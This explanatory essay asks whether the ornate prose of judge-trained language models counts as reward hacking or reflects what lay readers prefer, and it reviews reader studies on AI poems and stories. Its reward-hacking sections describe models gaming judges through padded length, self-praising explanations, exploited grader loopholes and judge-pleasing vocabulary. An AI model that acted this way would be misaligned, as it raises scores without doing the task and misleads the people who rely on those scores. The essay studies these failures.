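# Does prose that AI judges favor exploit the judge or please ordinary readers?

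## How a model learns to write from a judge's scores

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers first fit those probabilities to a very large body of existing writing, then adjust them by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces an output, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an update makes outputs with high rewards more probable. For stories and poems, the procedure is usually a second model, the judge, which scores a text or picks the better of two. Models trained this way often write polished, ornate prose, and readers disagree about whether that makes it good.

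In mathematics, the scoring procedure can be a one-line rule. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that gives a reward of 1 when the model's answer is equivalent to the known answer and −1 when it isn't. For code, a computer runs test cases and records whether each passes. A short story has no known answer to check against. *LitBench* (2025), a collection of paired stories for testing judges, starts from the premise that writers given the same prompt may write different stories that are equally valid. A developer could still measure features such as spelling mistakes or variety in sentence length, but a dull story can do well on all such measures.

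Human readers could supply the scores instead, if there were enough of them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories and needed on the order of 100,000 graded samples to get the full benefit. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 6,600 hours just to read that many stories, so developers use a model to do the grading.

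That choice assumes that recognizing the better of two stories is easier than writing it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested this assumption on two small models from the Qwen3 family. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs, and kept the winner. The kept story beat a single unselected story more than half the time even when the model had only two to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. A stronger language model, GPT-5.2, judged these results, not human readers. The test therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a small model can pick out stories a larger model would also rate highly.

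### One training step

Suppose the prompt asks for the opening paragraph of a story about a man who returns to his childhood home. The model writes three versions, A, B and C, and the judge scores them 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. (These scores are invented.) A widely used training method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, turns each score into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

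advantage = (score − average of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The average score is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.16, so version A gets an advantage of +0.93, B gets +0.46 and C gets −1.39. The update changes the model's parameters so that, after that prompt, A's tokens become more probable, B's slightly more probable and C's less probable. A cap keeps each update small. The process repeats with a new prompt and three new versions for hundreds or thousands of steps.

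Only the differences between scores within the group affect the update, so scores of 10, 9 and 5 would produce exactly the same update as 8, 7 and 3. The update also contains no information about why A scored 8. If A happened to open with a simile, the simile becomes more probable along with everything else in A, whether or not it affected the score. Such accidents mostly cancel out over many prompts, but a feature that regularly goes with high scores becomes a habit.

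The judge can also rank versions without giving marks. Motwani and colleagues have it compare every pair in the group, and a version's reward is the share of the other versions that it beats. In a group of three, if A beats B and C, and B beats C, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The average is always one half, so rewards can't all drift upward over a training run, as marks out of ten can. They used eight versions per prompt, so the judge makes 28 comparisons for each criterion. Jia and colleagues use fewer comparisons by picking one version at random as a reference and giving +1 to each version that beats it and −1 to the rest.

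### What sort of judge

Some judges are reward models trained on human choices. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training fits a model whose score is higher for the marked response. For *RLMR* (2025), a project on creative writing, the data came to 200,000 such samples, with people choosing on quality, style, reading experience and how well the response followed the prompt. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, ties the scores to the odds of a choice:

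probability that a reader picks the first text = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

A text that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores three points above it about 95%. The finished reward model returns only a number, without reasons, and that number can only be as good as the choices the model was trained on. Those choices aren't always made by people. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for Chinese holiday greetings on pairs that language-model agents had sorted by arguing for and against each greeting.

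A general language model can act as the judge with no special training. The developer instructs it to grade the text and uses the grade as the reward. Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic, write out its reasoning about a story's merits and then give a score out of 100. When it graded the same story several times, the scores typically varied by four or five points. Training directly on those scores raised them by 39 points. Claude stood in for a human expert in this experiment, so the gain is on Claude's scale and doesn't show how much better a person would find the stories.

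The developer can also give the grader a rubric, a written checklist of what a good response contains. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 7 to 20 yes-or-no items for each prompt, weighted 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. The reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all the items. For example, a story rubric might have an essential item (every character in the prompt appears), an important one (the dialogue sounds natural) and an optional one (the ending is unexpected). A story that meets the first two but not the last gets 1.7 ÷ 2.0, or 0.85.

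Gunjal and colleagues worked on medicine and science, where many rubric items are close to matters of fact. Items about prose leave more to judgment. Motwani and colleagues contrast checking whether a medical answer lists all the side effects of a suggested treatment with checking whether a story has a clear plot structure. The rubric that Wei and colleagues wrote for greetings gives 30% of the weight to language quality, 30% to creativity, 15% each to emotional resonance and cultural fit, and 10% to richness of content. A rubric like this narrows the question, but a judge still has to decide how creative a greeting is, and in training that judge is normally a general language model. Often a model writes the rubric too. For *Writer-R1* (2026), researchers trained a small model on 19,000 pairs of prompts and rubrics to produce criteria for new writing tasks.

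Large developers often document their training incompletely, so outsiders know only part of what they do. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), recent technical reports suggest that developers increasingly use such criteria to train commercial-scale models. GLM-5, for instance, has expressiveness and creativity among its criteria for chat and role-play. Developers also combine methods. The *RLMR* project used its reward model to judge overall quality and a general model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check whether a text met every explicit demand in the prompt.

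Studies disagree on which kind of judge best matches human choices. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested several on 500 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had labelled. A score-only reward model matched the screenwriters' choice 54.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Two general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, matched it 60% and 62% of the time, and a judge that Li and colleagues had trained to write out a comparison before choosing matched it 68.3% of the time. By contrast, Jia and colleagues' own score-only model did better than a general one on cultural and creative writing, matching the human choice 64.7% of the time against 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their company had built both the training data and the test, which may explain much of that lead.

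### Ornate and plain

Ornate prose is dense with figures of speech, rare words and heightened rhythm, whatever its sense. Take a plain sentence:

*The kitchen was cold when she came down, and the back door was open.*

And an ornate rewriting:

*Cold had taken lodgings in the kitchen overnight, a patient, pewter-coloured tenant, and the back door hung ajar like a mouth that had mislaid the end of its sentence.*

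Both versions describe a cold kitchen and an open door, but the second adds a lodger, a colour and a mouth, and leaves out the woman. One reader will find it vivid, while another will wonder what the image of the door as a mouth means and why it matters. Calling the second version "ornate" doesn't settle which reader is right, because plenty of admired writing is ornate.

### Measuring what readers choose

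In a blind comparison, readers choose between texts without knowing who or what wrote them. A reader might see a poem by a published poet and one by a model, labeled only "A" and "B", and say which is better. Hiding the source keeps opinions about machines or famous poets from affecting the choice. Careful experimenters also shuffle the order, since people may favor whichever text they read first.

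The win rate is the share of comparisons in which readers choose one kind of text over another, so 50% means that neither is ahead. Motwani and colleagues had three professional annotators compare 500 pairs of stories each, in random order, and the annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

A win rate depends on the opponent, though. Those annotators compared the trained model with its own untrained version, a small model. Against a model twice the size, and with GPT-5.2 choosing instead of people, the trained model won only 40% of the time, up from 12.1% before training. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, human readers preferred the newly trained model's story 72.4% of the time, preferred the older version's 17.5% of the time and called the remaining 10.1% a tie. Excluding the ties raises the win rate to 80.5%.

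Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement. Suppose two readers judge the same 100 pairs and each picks the model's text half the time. They would agree on about 50 pairs by chance. If they agree on 80, that is 30 more than chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.6. Motwani and colleagues cite roughly that value for expert readers of creative writing and call it moderate. Even experts therefore disagree on a fair number of stories, and no judge can match every expert.

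### Two readings of a rising score

Suppose that after thousands of these steps, a model's descriptions of kitchens are full of lodgers and mouths, and its judge's scores have risen throughout.

One reading is that the training exploits a regular flaw in the judge's scores. Jia and colleagues report, for example, that reward models often score longer responses higher. If figures of speech and rare words happen to trigger a similar flaw, the model learns to use more of them because they raise its score. The reward goes up but the writing gets no better for anyone, which is roughly what researchers mean by reward hacking.

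The other explanation is that the judge has learned what readers like. It was trained on many human choices, directly if it is a reward model, or indirectly through the text and feedback used to train a general model. Many people, given the two kitchens, would choose the one with the lodger. In that case the training has worked as its developers intended, and the readers who object have different taste. The judge's scores would rise under either explanation, so we need evidence from human readers to tell which is right.

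## What reward hacking means when the goal is good prose

Whether ornate prose counts as reward hacking depends partly on the definition. Researchers use the term in two senses, which can lead to different answers when the task is writing.

The older sense of reward hacking depends on what the designer intended. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans offices. If the robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it can close its eyes. If its designer notices that clean offices go with heavy use of bleach and rewards that use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Both tricks satisfy the formal objective but defeat its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) keeps this sense, defining reward hacking as an "effective but unintended" way to obtain reward. The bleach case also illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles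 Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes gaming a reward from tampering with the process that produces it, for instance by changing the code. A model that only writes stories can't reach the judge's code, so gaming is the concern here. According to the paper, better reward models could in principle solve gaming problems, but that helps only if the developer knows what a better judge of prose would reward.

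The other sense leaves intentions out and compares two numbers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward used in training the proxy and the reward the designer cares about the true reward. A policy, written π, is a model's whole pattern of behavior: here, the probability it gives to every possible text for every prompt. J(π) is the reward that policy earns on average. The proxy and the true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

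J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Reward hacking is possible when some change in behavior raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen earns nothing and gives the owner 2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its reward rises to 1 and the owner's benefit falls to 1. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom would have been safe, because no switch could then raise the robot's reward while lowering the owner's benefit.

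This definition is too broad. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all policies are allowed, including random mixtures, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. No judge of fiction will meet that standard, so we can infer almost nothing about the stories a particular model writes after training from the fact that its judge is hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises the same objection in general terms.

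Later definitions are based on the effects of training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says hacking occurs when training shifts a model toward outputs that maximize the proxy while the true objective suffers. Other definitions include cases where the true objective stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's job was to identify defects, and it became no more precise at doing so. It seems right to count that as hacking, so the term here covers any gain in the judge's score that leaves performance on the target the same or worse.

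Suppose a developer wants lay readers to like her model's stories, and training fills the stories with lodgers and pewter. She didn't intend this and finds it embarrassing, but lay readers like the stories more than before. In the gap-based sense, this isn't a hack, because the score and the target rose together. In the intention-based sense, the answer depends on how one describes her intention, since she got the approval she wanted through a style she didn't want. Suppose instead that she knows her judge overrates long stories but trains on its scores anyway because it's cheap. The resulting padding doesn't surprise her, but there is still a gap between the score and the target. The gap-based sense is easier to test, though both need something to compare the score with.

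### Pushing a score too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training pushes harder on an imperfect proxy. They used GPT-3-generation models, so the specific numbers are dated, but the design has lasted. Human labels cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The team used it to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized responses against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Overoptimization is the stretch after the peak, where the gold score falls as the proxy score rises.

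One of their methods was to draw many responses and keep the one the proxy scored highest. For that method they found

gold score gained = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. The gain peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and has vanished by d = α ÷ β. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, readers would be happiest at a distance of 5 and back where they started at 10. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it went on to predict results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula was d × (α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger proxies had a smaller β, meaning that they withstood more pressure.

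Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. If the developer lets the model drift further than the data can support, the additional training risks overoptimization.

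Two of the mechanisms that Gao and colleagues discuss matter for prose. The first is random error in the scores. Suppose a judge's score is a story's real quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. A story that scores 2 points above average will then, on average, be only 1 point better than average. Quality still improves, but by less than the scores do. The second mechanism is worse because it can lower quality. A feature such as length may go with quality in the texts the reward model learned from, so the model gives higher scores to longer texts, however long they already are. Training then pushes length past the point where it helps. Ornateness could easily behave the same way, since a reader who enjoys one good simile in a paragraph may be tired of them by the fifth. If a judge rewards the fifth simile as well as the first, training on its scores would improve a model's prose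 for a while and then make it worse.

In both experiments, the researchers picked a model in advance to serve as the target, so nobody could dispute what counted as success, but prose has no such model.

### Which readers

At least three targets are available, and developers seldom say which they have in mind. One is lay readers' first preference, meaning what people without literary training choose after one quick reading. Another is lay readers' considered preference, or what the same people would choose after rereading, comparing, and getting to know more writing of the kind. The remaining one is the judgment of trained readers, such as graduates of creative writing programs. (One could add more. A publisher might care whether a thousand stories differ from one another, which no comparison of two stories will measure.)

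The gap between first and considered preference appears in the cleaning example too. Amodei and colleagues suppose that the designer wants to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the office in detail. Asking this every time is impractical, so the designer settles for whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. If considered preference is the real target, a quick choice between two stories is only a proxy for it, and a judge trained on quick choices approximates that proxy.

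Trained judgment differs from considered preference in more than the amount of practice. A lay reader may think hard about the kitchen with the lodger and still like it, while a trained reader who has read many like it may not, and neither could point to a mistake the other has made.

Skalse and colleagues' condition for hackability still holds when the proxy and the true reward are swapped. So if lay readers prefer one model's stories and trained readers prefer another's, each group's approval is a hackable proxy for the other's. A single training run can therefore be a success by one standard and a hack by the other. Wahi asks that any study state what its independent measure of quality captures, instead of treating it as the truth. For prose, that means saying which readers' preferences it reflects.

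### The argument that ornate prose is not hacking

With the target named, the defense of ornate prose is short:

1. Training on a judge makes a model's prose more ornate.
2. Lay readers prefer that prose.
3. Lay readers' approval is the target.

So the judge is picking out the prose its developers wanted, and is not being gamed. The argument is good if its premises hold, but each of them could be false.

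One could test the claim about training by counting figures of speech and rare words in the same model's answers to the same prompts before and after training on a judge. The claim fails if the count doesn't rise, or if it had already risen at an earlier stage. The available evidence is indirect. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of open models from the raw base model through later training, and measured how predictable each stage's short stories were to a base model from the other family. By the end, the stories were about 8% less surprising per token in one family and 24% less in the other. Nearly all of that change came when the models learned to imitate example answers. The next stage, in which they learned from ranked pairs of answers, reversed a little of it. If ornateness follows the same pattern, it comes more from the example answers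 than from the judge. But predictability is a different property from ornateness, since a string of stock metaphors is both ornate and predictable, and a plain sentence can be surprising.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) deals a little more directly with style. It compares a base version of GPT-3.5 with its instruction-tuned version. Informational genres changed little on the study's stylistic scales, while fiction, already near one extreme, moved further toward it. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, though, so this comparison can't isolate a judge's effect either. If the claim about training proved false, ornate prose would have some other origin and would not be a hack of the judge.

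The claim that lay readers prefer ornate prose needs a blind comparison between plainer and more ornate versions. It fails if they choose the ornate version no more than half the time. Even if they choose it more often, ornateness may not be the reason, because training on a judge changes many things at once. A trained model may write longer stories with fewer loose ends, and readers may like those qualities while only tolerating the metaphors. Separating these effects would take pairs of texts that differ only in ornateness. Readers' approval can also rise and then fall as training continues, so they may prefer prose from a lightly trained model but not from a heavily trained one.

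The claim about the target concerns what developers want, so developers' choices can refute it but evidence about readers can't. In projects like those of Jia and colleagues and Li and colleagues, lay approval was not quite the target. Jia and colleagues count both excessive length and explanations in which a model praises or justifies its own text as reward hacking. With a score-only reward model, those explanations made up about 22% of the average response's length, compared with about 4% in their final model. Jia and colleagues classed the explanations as hacks without asking whether some lay readers might like them, which suggests that their target was "genuine writing proficiency" and not approval as such. Li and colleagues tested judges against professional screenwriters' choices, so they took trained readers as the standard, at least for that test.

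One may also argue that developers ought to aim at something better than first impressions. That is a reason to change the target, but it doesn't make the training reward hacking under the original target.

### Judge error, the wrong target and misled raters

Complaints about AI prose often run together three faults that call for different remedies.

Judge error is a high score for text that no group of human readers would rate highly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that its method learned to penalize during training on creative writing, including story text broken up by malformed words and stray foreign characters. No readers, lay or trained, want that, so a reward model that scores it well is wrong and should be corrected. Wang and colleagues add that when the judge is a language model, the writer's reward inherits that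 model's blind spots and habits of language.

An error in the judge doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Wahi points out that a judge which adds the same constant to every score is inaccurate but harmless, since it still ranks texts correctly. An error also does no harm if the model never produces the text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with judges that sometimes accepted nonsense, such as a lone bracket, as a correct answer. For each kind of nonsense, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit a flaw, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone picked out the right kind in only 6. Similarly, a fiction judge that overrated stories in mock Latin would do no harm with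 a model that writes none, but even a mild bias toward figures of speech could be exploited, because almost any model already uses them.

The objection that a judge has the wrong target applies when it matches its intended readers well, but the developer picked the wrong readers or gave them too little time. Improving the judge won't help, because a more accurate judge of lay readers' first preferences would push the writing further in the same direction. Someone who dislikes the kitchen with the lodger, and learns that most lay readers like it, has this complaint.

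Misled raters are people whose choices don't match their own standards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't capture this, because their labels come from a model. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball, and people approved it even though it held nothing. The same list of penalized faults includes a similar problem in prose, dialogue whose lines seem dramatic and deep but contradict each other or go round in circles. A rater in a hurry may well choose such a scene, and a judge trained on that choice will learn the same preference. The remedy is to give raters more time, or perhaps questions that send them back to the text.

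Being misled looks much like having a taste that others find poor. A fair way to tell them apart is to have the same reader reread the text. If she rereads the dialogue, notices that the lines mean nothing and changes her choice, she had been misled. If she rereads the lodger and the pewter and still likes them, that's her taste, even if it dismays an expert. The test can fail if she hears an expert's explanation between readings, because she may change her answer out of deference.

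### What training changed

All of these definitions describe a change. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare the trained model with a base policy, the model as it was before optimization. They require that the proxy agree to some degree with the true reward on the base policy's outputs. Without that condition, training a model on the exact opposite of quality could count as hacking, even though the reward was never a reasonable stand-in for quality. Under their definition, hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. For fiction, this means that the judge tends to agree with readers about the stories the model wrote before optimization, and that readers like its stories less afterward.

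Lyu and colleagues similarly count a flaw as exploited only when its rate has risen at least five percentage points above its level at the start of training, so that the judge's original mistakes aren't treated as hacking. Wahi measures hacking as the change in the gap between the judge's average score and the true average from before training to after. This works only if both scores use the same scale, and Wahi recommends also reporting the two scores separately.

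Comparing AI with human authors doesn't show whether training on a judge improved the model's prose. If lay readers prefer a model's poems to those of published poets, training may have improved the poems, or it may have made them worse if the model was further ahead before training. The poets' work may also have been difficult on purpose. A loss to human authors is just as ambiguous, since a model can improve a great deal in training and still lose, as Motwani and colleagues' small model did against a larger one. The result can also depend on the kind of training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), trained readers often shifted toward the AI's imitation of an author once the model had learned from that author's complete works.

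A direct test would save versions of one model at several points in its training on a judge, have each version answer the same prompts, and ask readers from the target group to choose between the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The test needs several versions because readers' approval may rise and then fall. Comparisons between model and human writing still help test one premise of the argument, that lay readers prefer the kind of prose these models write.

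## What lay readers prefer when they do not know the author

One argument for ornate prose is that lay readers prefer it. In several relevant experiments, people without literary training judged human and AI writing while the researchers hid or falsified who wrote it. The AI writing did better in most of these experiments, the best known of which used poems.

### Ten poets and their imitations

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery picked ten poets writing in English, from Geoffrey Chaucer in the fourteenth century to Dorothea Lasky, born in 1978, along with Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, T.S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg and Sylvia Plath. They took five poems by each, all shorter than 30 lines and none among the poet's ten most popular on the website they used. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five for each, without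 asking for changes. That model is several generations old, so the results don't show what a current model would write.

In the guessing experiment, 1,634 participants from the United States each read ten poems in random order, five by one poet and five ChatGPT imitations of that poet, and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one. They were correct in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. They were more likely to think a human had written a poem when it was by ChatGPT than when it was by a real poet. The five poems they least often judged to be human-written were all by human poets. Readers hardly agreed with one another (kappa = 0.005). Most of their answers were guesses, with a slight shared bias toward the wrong answer.

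In the rating experiment, 696 new participants each rated ten of the hundred poems, one for each poet. Five were real and five were imitations. Participants used seven-point scales to rate 14 qualities, including overall quality, rhythm, beauty, wit and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that human poets had written all the poems, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing, so only the third group was strictly blind.

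ChatGPT's poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, averaged over all three groups. The gap was widest for rhythm, at 1.17 points, and only originality showed no clear difference. Each of the five imitations scored higher for overall quality than any of the five real poems. If authorship made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 252 tries. Porter and Machery had predicted before collecting the data that authorship would make no difference.

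Porter and Machery also ran a more cautious analysis, which allows for differences in quality between individual poems that are unrelated to who wrote them. The imitations still scored higher on nine qualities at the strict significance threshold they had set in advance, and on four more at a looser one. However, each poet supplied only one of the ten poems, so readers compared poems by some poets with imitations of others, and never a real Whitman with an imitation Whitman.

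The ratings help to explain the bad guesses. People in the group that knew nothing about authorship also guessed whether a human or an AI wrote each poem. Once Porter and Machery took account of how highly a reader had rated a poem, its real author no longer predicted the guess. They suggest that readers expect to like human poems more, so they take enjoying a poem as a sign that a human wrote it.

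The rating experiment measured quick reactions, which this report calls first preferences. Participants spent about ten minutes, judging by their pay ($2.00 at $11.99 an hour), reading ten poems, scoring each on 14 qualities and answering questions about themselves.

### Davis's objections

Newspapers reported that the study showed people prefer ChatGPT's verse to Shakespeare's. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all fifty imitations. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he urged anyone who believed the newspapers' claim to download the poems and read them.

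One of the poems was actually Chaucer's own work, the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing. The experiment marked readers wrong for correctly crediting it to a human. But it was one poem in a hundred, so rescoring it could add only about one percentage point to the 46.6%.

Davis found almost no original thoughts, metaphors or phrases in the other 49. All but two were in iambic or trochaic meter, in which stressed and unstressed syllables alternate. Forty-two were in four-line stanzas, almost always with one of two simple rhyme schemes. The poems used easier vocabulary than the real ones and contained no literary or historical allusions. Apart from the Shakespeare imitations, which were at least sonnets, they didn't resemble the style of the poets named in the prompts.

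Because of this regularity, Davis objects to the title of the original paper, which calls AI poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry. He wrote a simple rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time on both the imitations and the real poems, but he devised it after reading them, which inflates that figure. It was also right on 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology, although that test only measures how often it mistakes human poems for ChatGPT's. Even so, he has shown that the poems were easy to tell apart for anyone who knew what to look for, and that these readers didn't know. He suspects that they would have scored very high after seeing five examples of each kind.

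Davis also points out how little poetry the participants knew. In the guessing experiment, 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less, and 66.8% weren't at all familiar with the poet they had to judge. Porter and Machery found that more experienced readers guessed no better, but that comparison included only about 160 people who read poetry more often. The participants' inexperience is a serious weakness for deciding whether AI poems are good, but it makes the sample close to ideal for learning what lay readers like.

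Davis's objection to the choice of poets matters more here. He argues that most of the ten didn't write for a mass audience and that their poems are "difficult and spiky". Longfellow, Tennyson, Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better against the same imitations. If so, the experiment measured how far lay readers' taste is from a particular canon, and ChatGPT's poems happened to be closer to that taste. Davis also cites a case from the 1920s, when the critic I.A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the poets' names. According to George Orwell, many of them praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and were cool toward a sonnet by John Donne.

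However, Davis accepts the central finding. He agrees with Porter and Machery about why lay readers preferred the imitations, and he says preferring a cheerful, shallow poem is perhaps "perfectly reasonable", though he insists that the real Whitman is incomparably better. He disagrees mostly with the title and what the press made of it.

### Six short stories

In *Bot or not* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked similar questions about fiction. They took three stories from established literary publications and had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each. The model was "ChatGPT 4.0", according to The Indian Express, and each story took about five minutes to read.

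In the main experiment, 1,682 people each read one story. Half were told that a human had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the truth. No one was strictly blind to authorship, because everyone was told who the author was supposed to be. But human and AI stories carried each label equally often, so averaging over the labels shows the effect of the text itself.

Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that readers rated AI stories modestly higher than human ones, by 6% for quality and 8% for how engaging they were. Readers also rated a story higher when they believed a human had written it, whether or not that was true.

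In an interview reported in La Nación's *Los lectores prefieren las historias creadas por una IA*, Weisberg explained that the experiment measured "quality" by how far participants agreed with statements about the story, for example that its style was advanced or that its characters had depth. A reader could think a style advanced without enjoying it much. The engagement measure is closer to liking, and the AI stories scored higher on that too.

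In two further experiments, 424 and 481 people each read one human story and one AI story on the same theme and were asked which was which. TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania* reports accuracies of 39.93% and 51.97%. Sears and Weisberg found no general evidence that people could tell the stories apart.

That conclusion is fair, but 40% is lower than guessing would likely produce. If 424 people guessed at random, between 45% and 55% of them would be right about nineteen times out of twenty. Readers in that experiment must have leaned toward the wrong answer, as readers of the poems had. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the discussion in the published paper gives almost the same explanation as Porter and Machery. Readers liked the AI story more, thought poorly of AI, and concluded that the better story must be the human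 one.

The lean had disappeared by the later experiment, some months afterward, perhaps because people had grown more used to AI writing. In these experiments, readers who reported more knowledge of AI guessed the author more accurately, but those who reported more knowledge of fiction did not. Weisberg suggests that regular users learn to spot habits such as frequent dashes. If they do, blind comparisons will become harder to run, because experienced readers will recognize AI writing without being told.

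### What three pairs of stories can show

With 1,682 readers and six stories, each story had about 280 readers. That is enough to know fairly precisely how people like these readers rate those six stories. It tells us much less about AI stories in general, because a different three pairs might have given a different result. The uncertainty has two parts:

uncertainty in the average gap = √(s² ÷ number of pairs + 4r² ÷ number of readers)

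Here r is how much readers differ in rating the same story, and s is how much the true gap between AI and human varies from one pair to the next. If r is 1.2 points on a seven-point scale and s is 0.5, which are invented but plausible values, the uncertainty with three pairs and 1,682 readers is 0.29 points. Doubling the number of readers leaves it at 0.29, while doubling the number of pairs to six cuts it to 0.21. The same arithmetic applies to the ten poems, which is why the more cautious analysis gave weaker results there. As a cruder calculation, if AI stories and published stories were equally good on the whole, the AI would still win all three pairs one time in eight.

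The human stories weren't a random sample of human fiction either, because they came from literary publications, whose readers may enjoy subtlety more than most people do. A thriller or a romance might have done as well as the AI stories, just as Kipling's poems might have done as well as ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT 4.0 is older than the projects described earlier that train a model directly on a judge's scores to write fiction, such as Ye and Benton's. What readers liked in its stories therefore did not come from that kind of training. A newer model might please lay readers more, or it might have passed the point where the judge's score and readers' approval rise together. We can't tell which from this experiment.

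Another group of experiments gave the opposite result on much the same question. Haoran Chu and his co-author, writing in Down To Earth, report that they prompted ChatGPT for three narratives based on descriptions in published studies, and had over 2,000 people read and rate stories. In three experiments, readers found the human-written stories generally more "transporting", whatever the label. Being transported is close to being absorbed, the very thing on which Sears and Weisberg's AI stories did better. The studies differ in their human stories, their prompts and perhaps their versions of ChatGPT, so I wouldn't want to

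 choose between them. With only three AI stories on each side, the luck of which stories the researchers used could produce the whole conflict.

Less formal tests mostly favor the AI. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by him and other award-winning authors and some by AI, and asked visitors to rate each one and guess its origin. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that 964 people voted. Collectively, they identified three origins correctly, got three wrong and couldn't decide on two. An AI story received the highest rating, and the AI stories had a higher average rating than the human ones. The voters chose to take part and knew that some stories were AI, which makes them hard to compare with a paid panel. They presumably read fantasy, so unfamiliarity with the genre is a less likely explanation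 for their preference. More controlled comparisons include *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, which recruited both trained and lay readers.

### The text and the label

In these experiments, lay readers often prefer the AI's text, but they like any text less when they think an AI wrote it.

ChatGPT's authorship added about 1.05 points to a poem's overall quality rating, and telling readers that an AI rather than a human had written the poem subtracted about 0.81. If the effects simply add, a ChatGPT poem would beat a human poem by only about a quarter of a point when both were labeled correctly. A survey that showed readers correctly labeled poems would therefore miss most of their preference for the AI's text.

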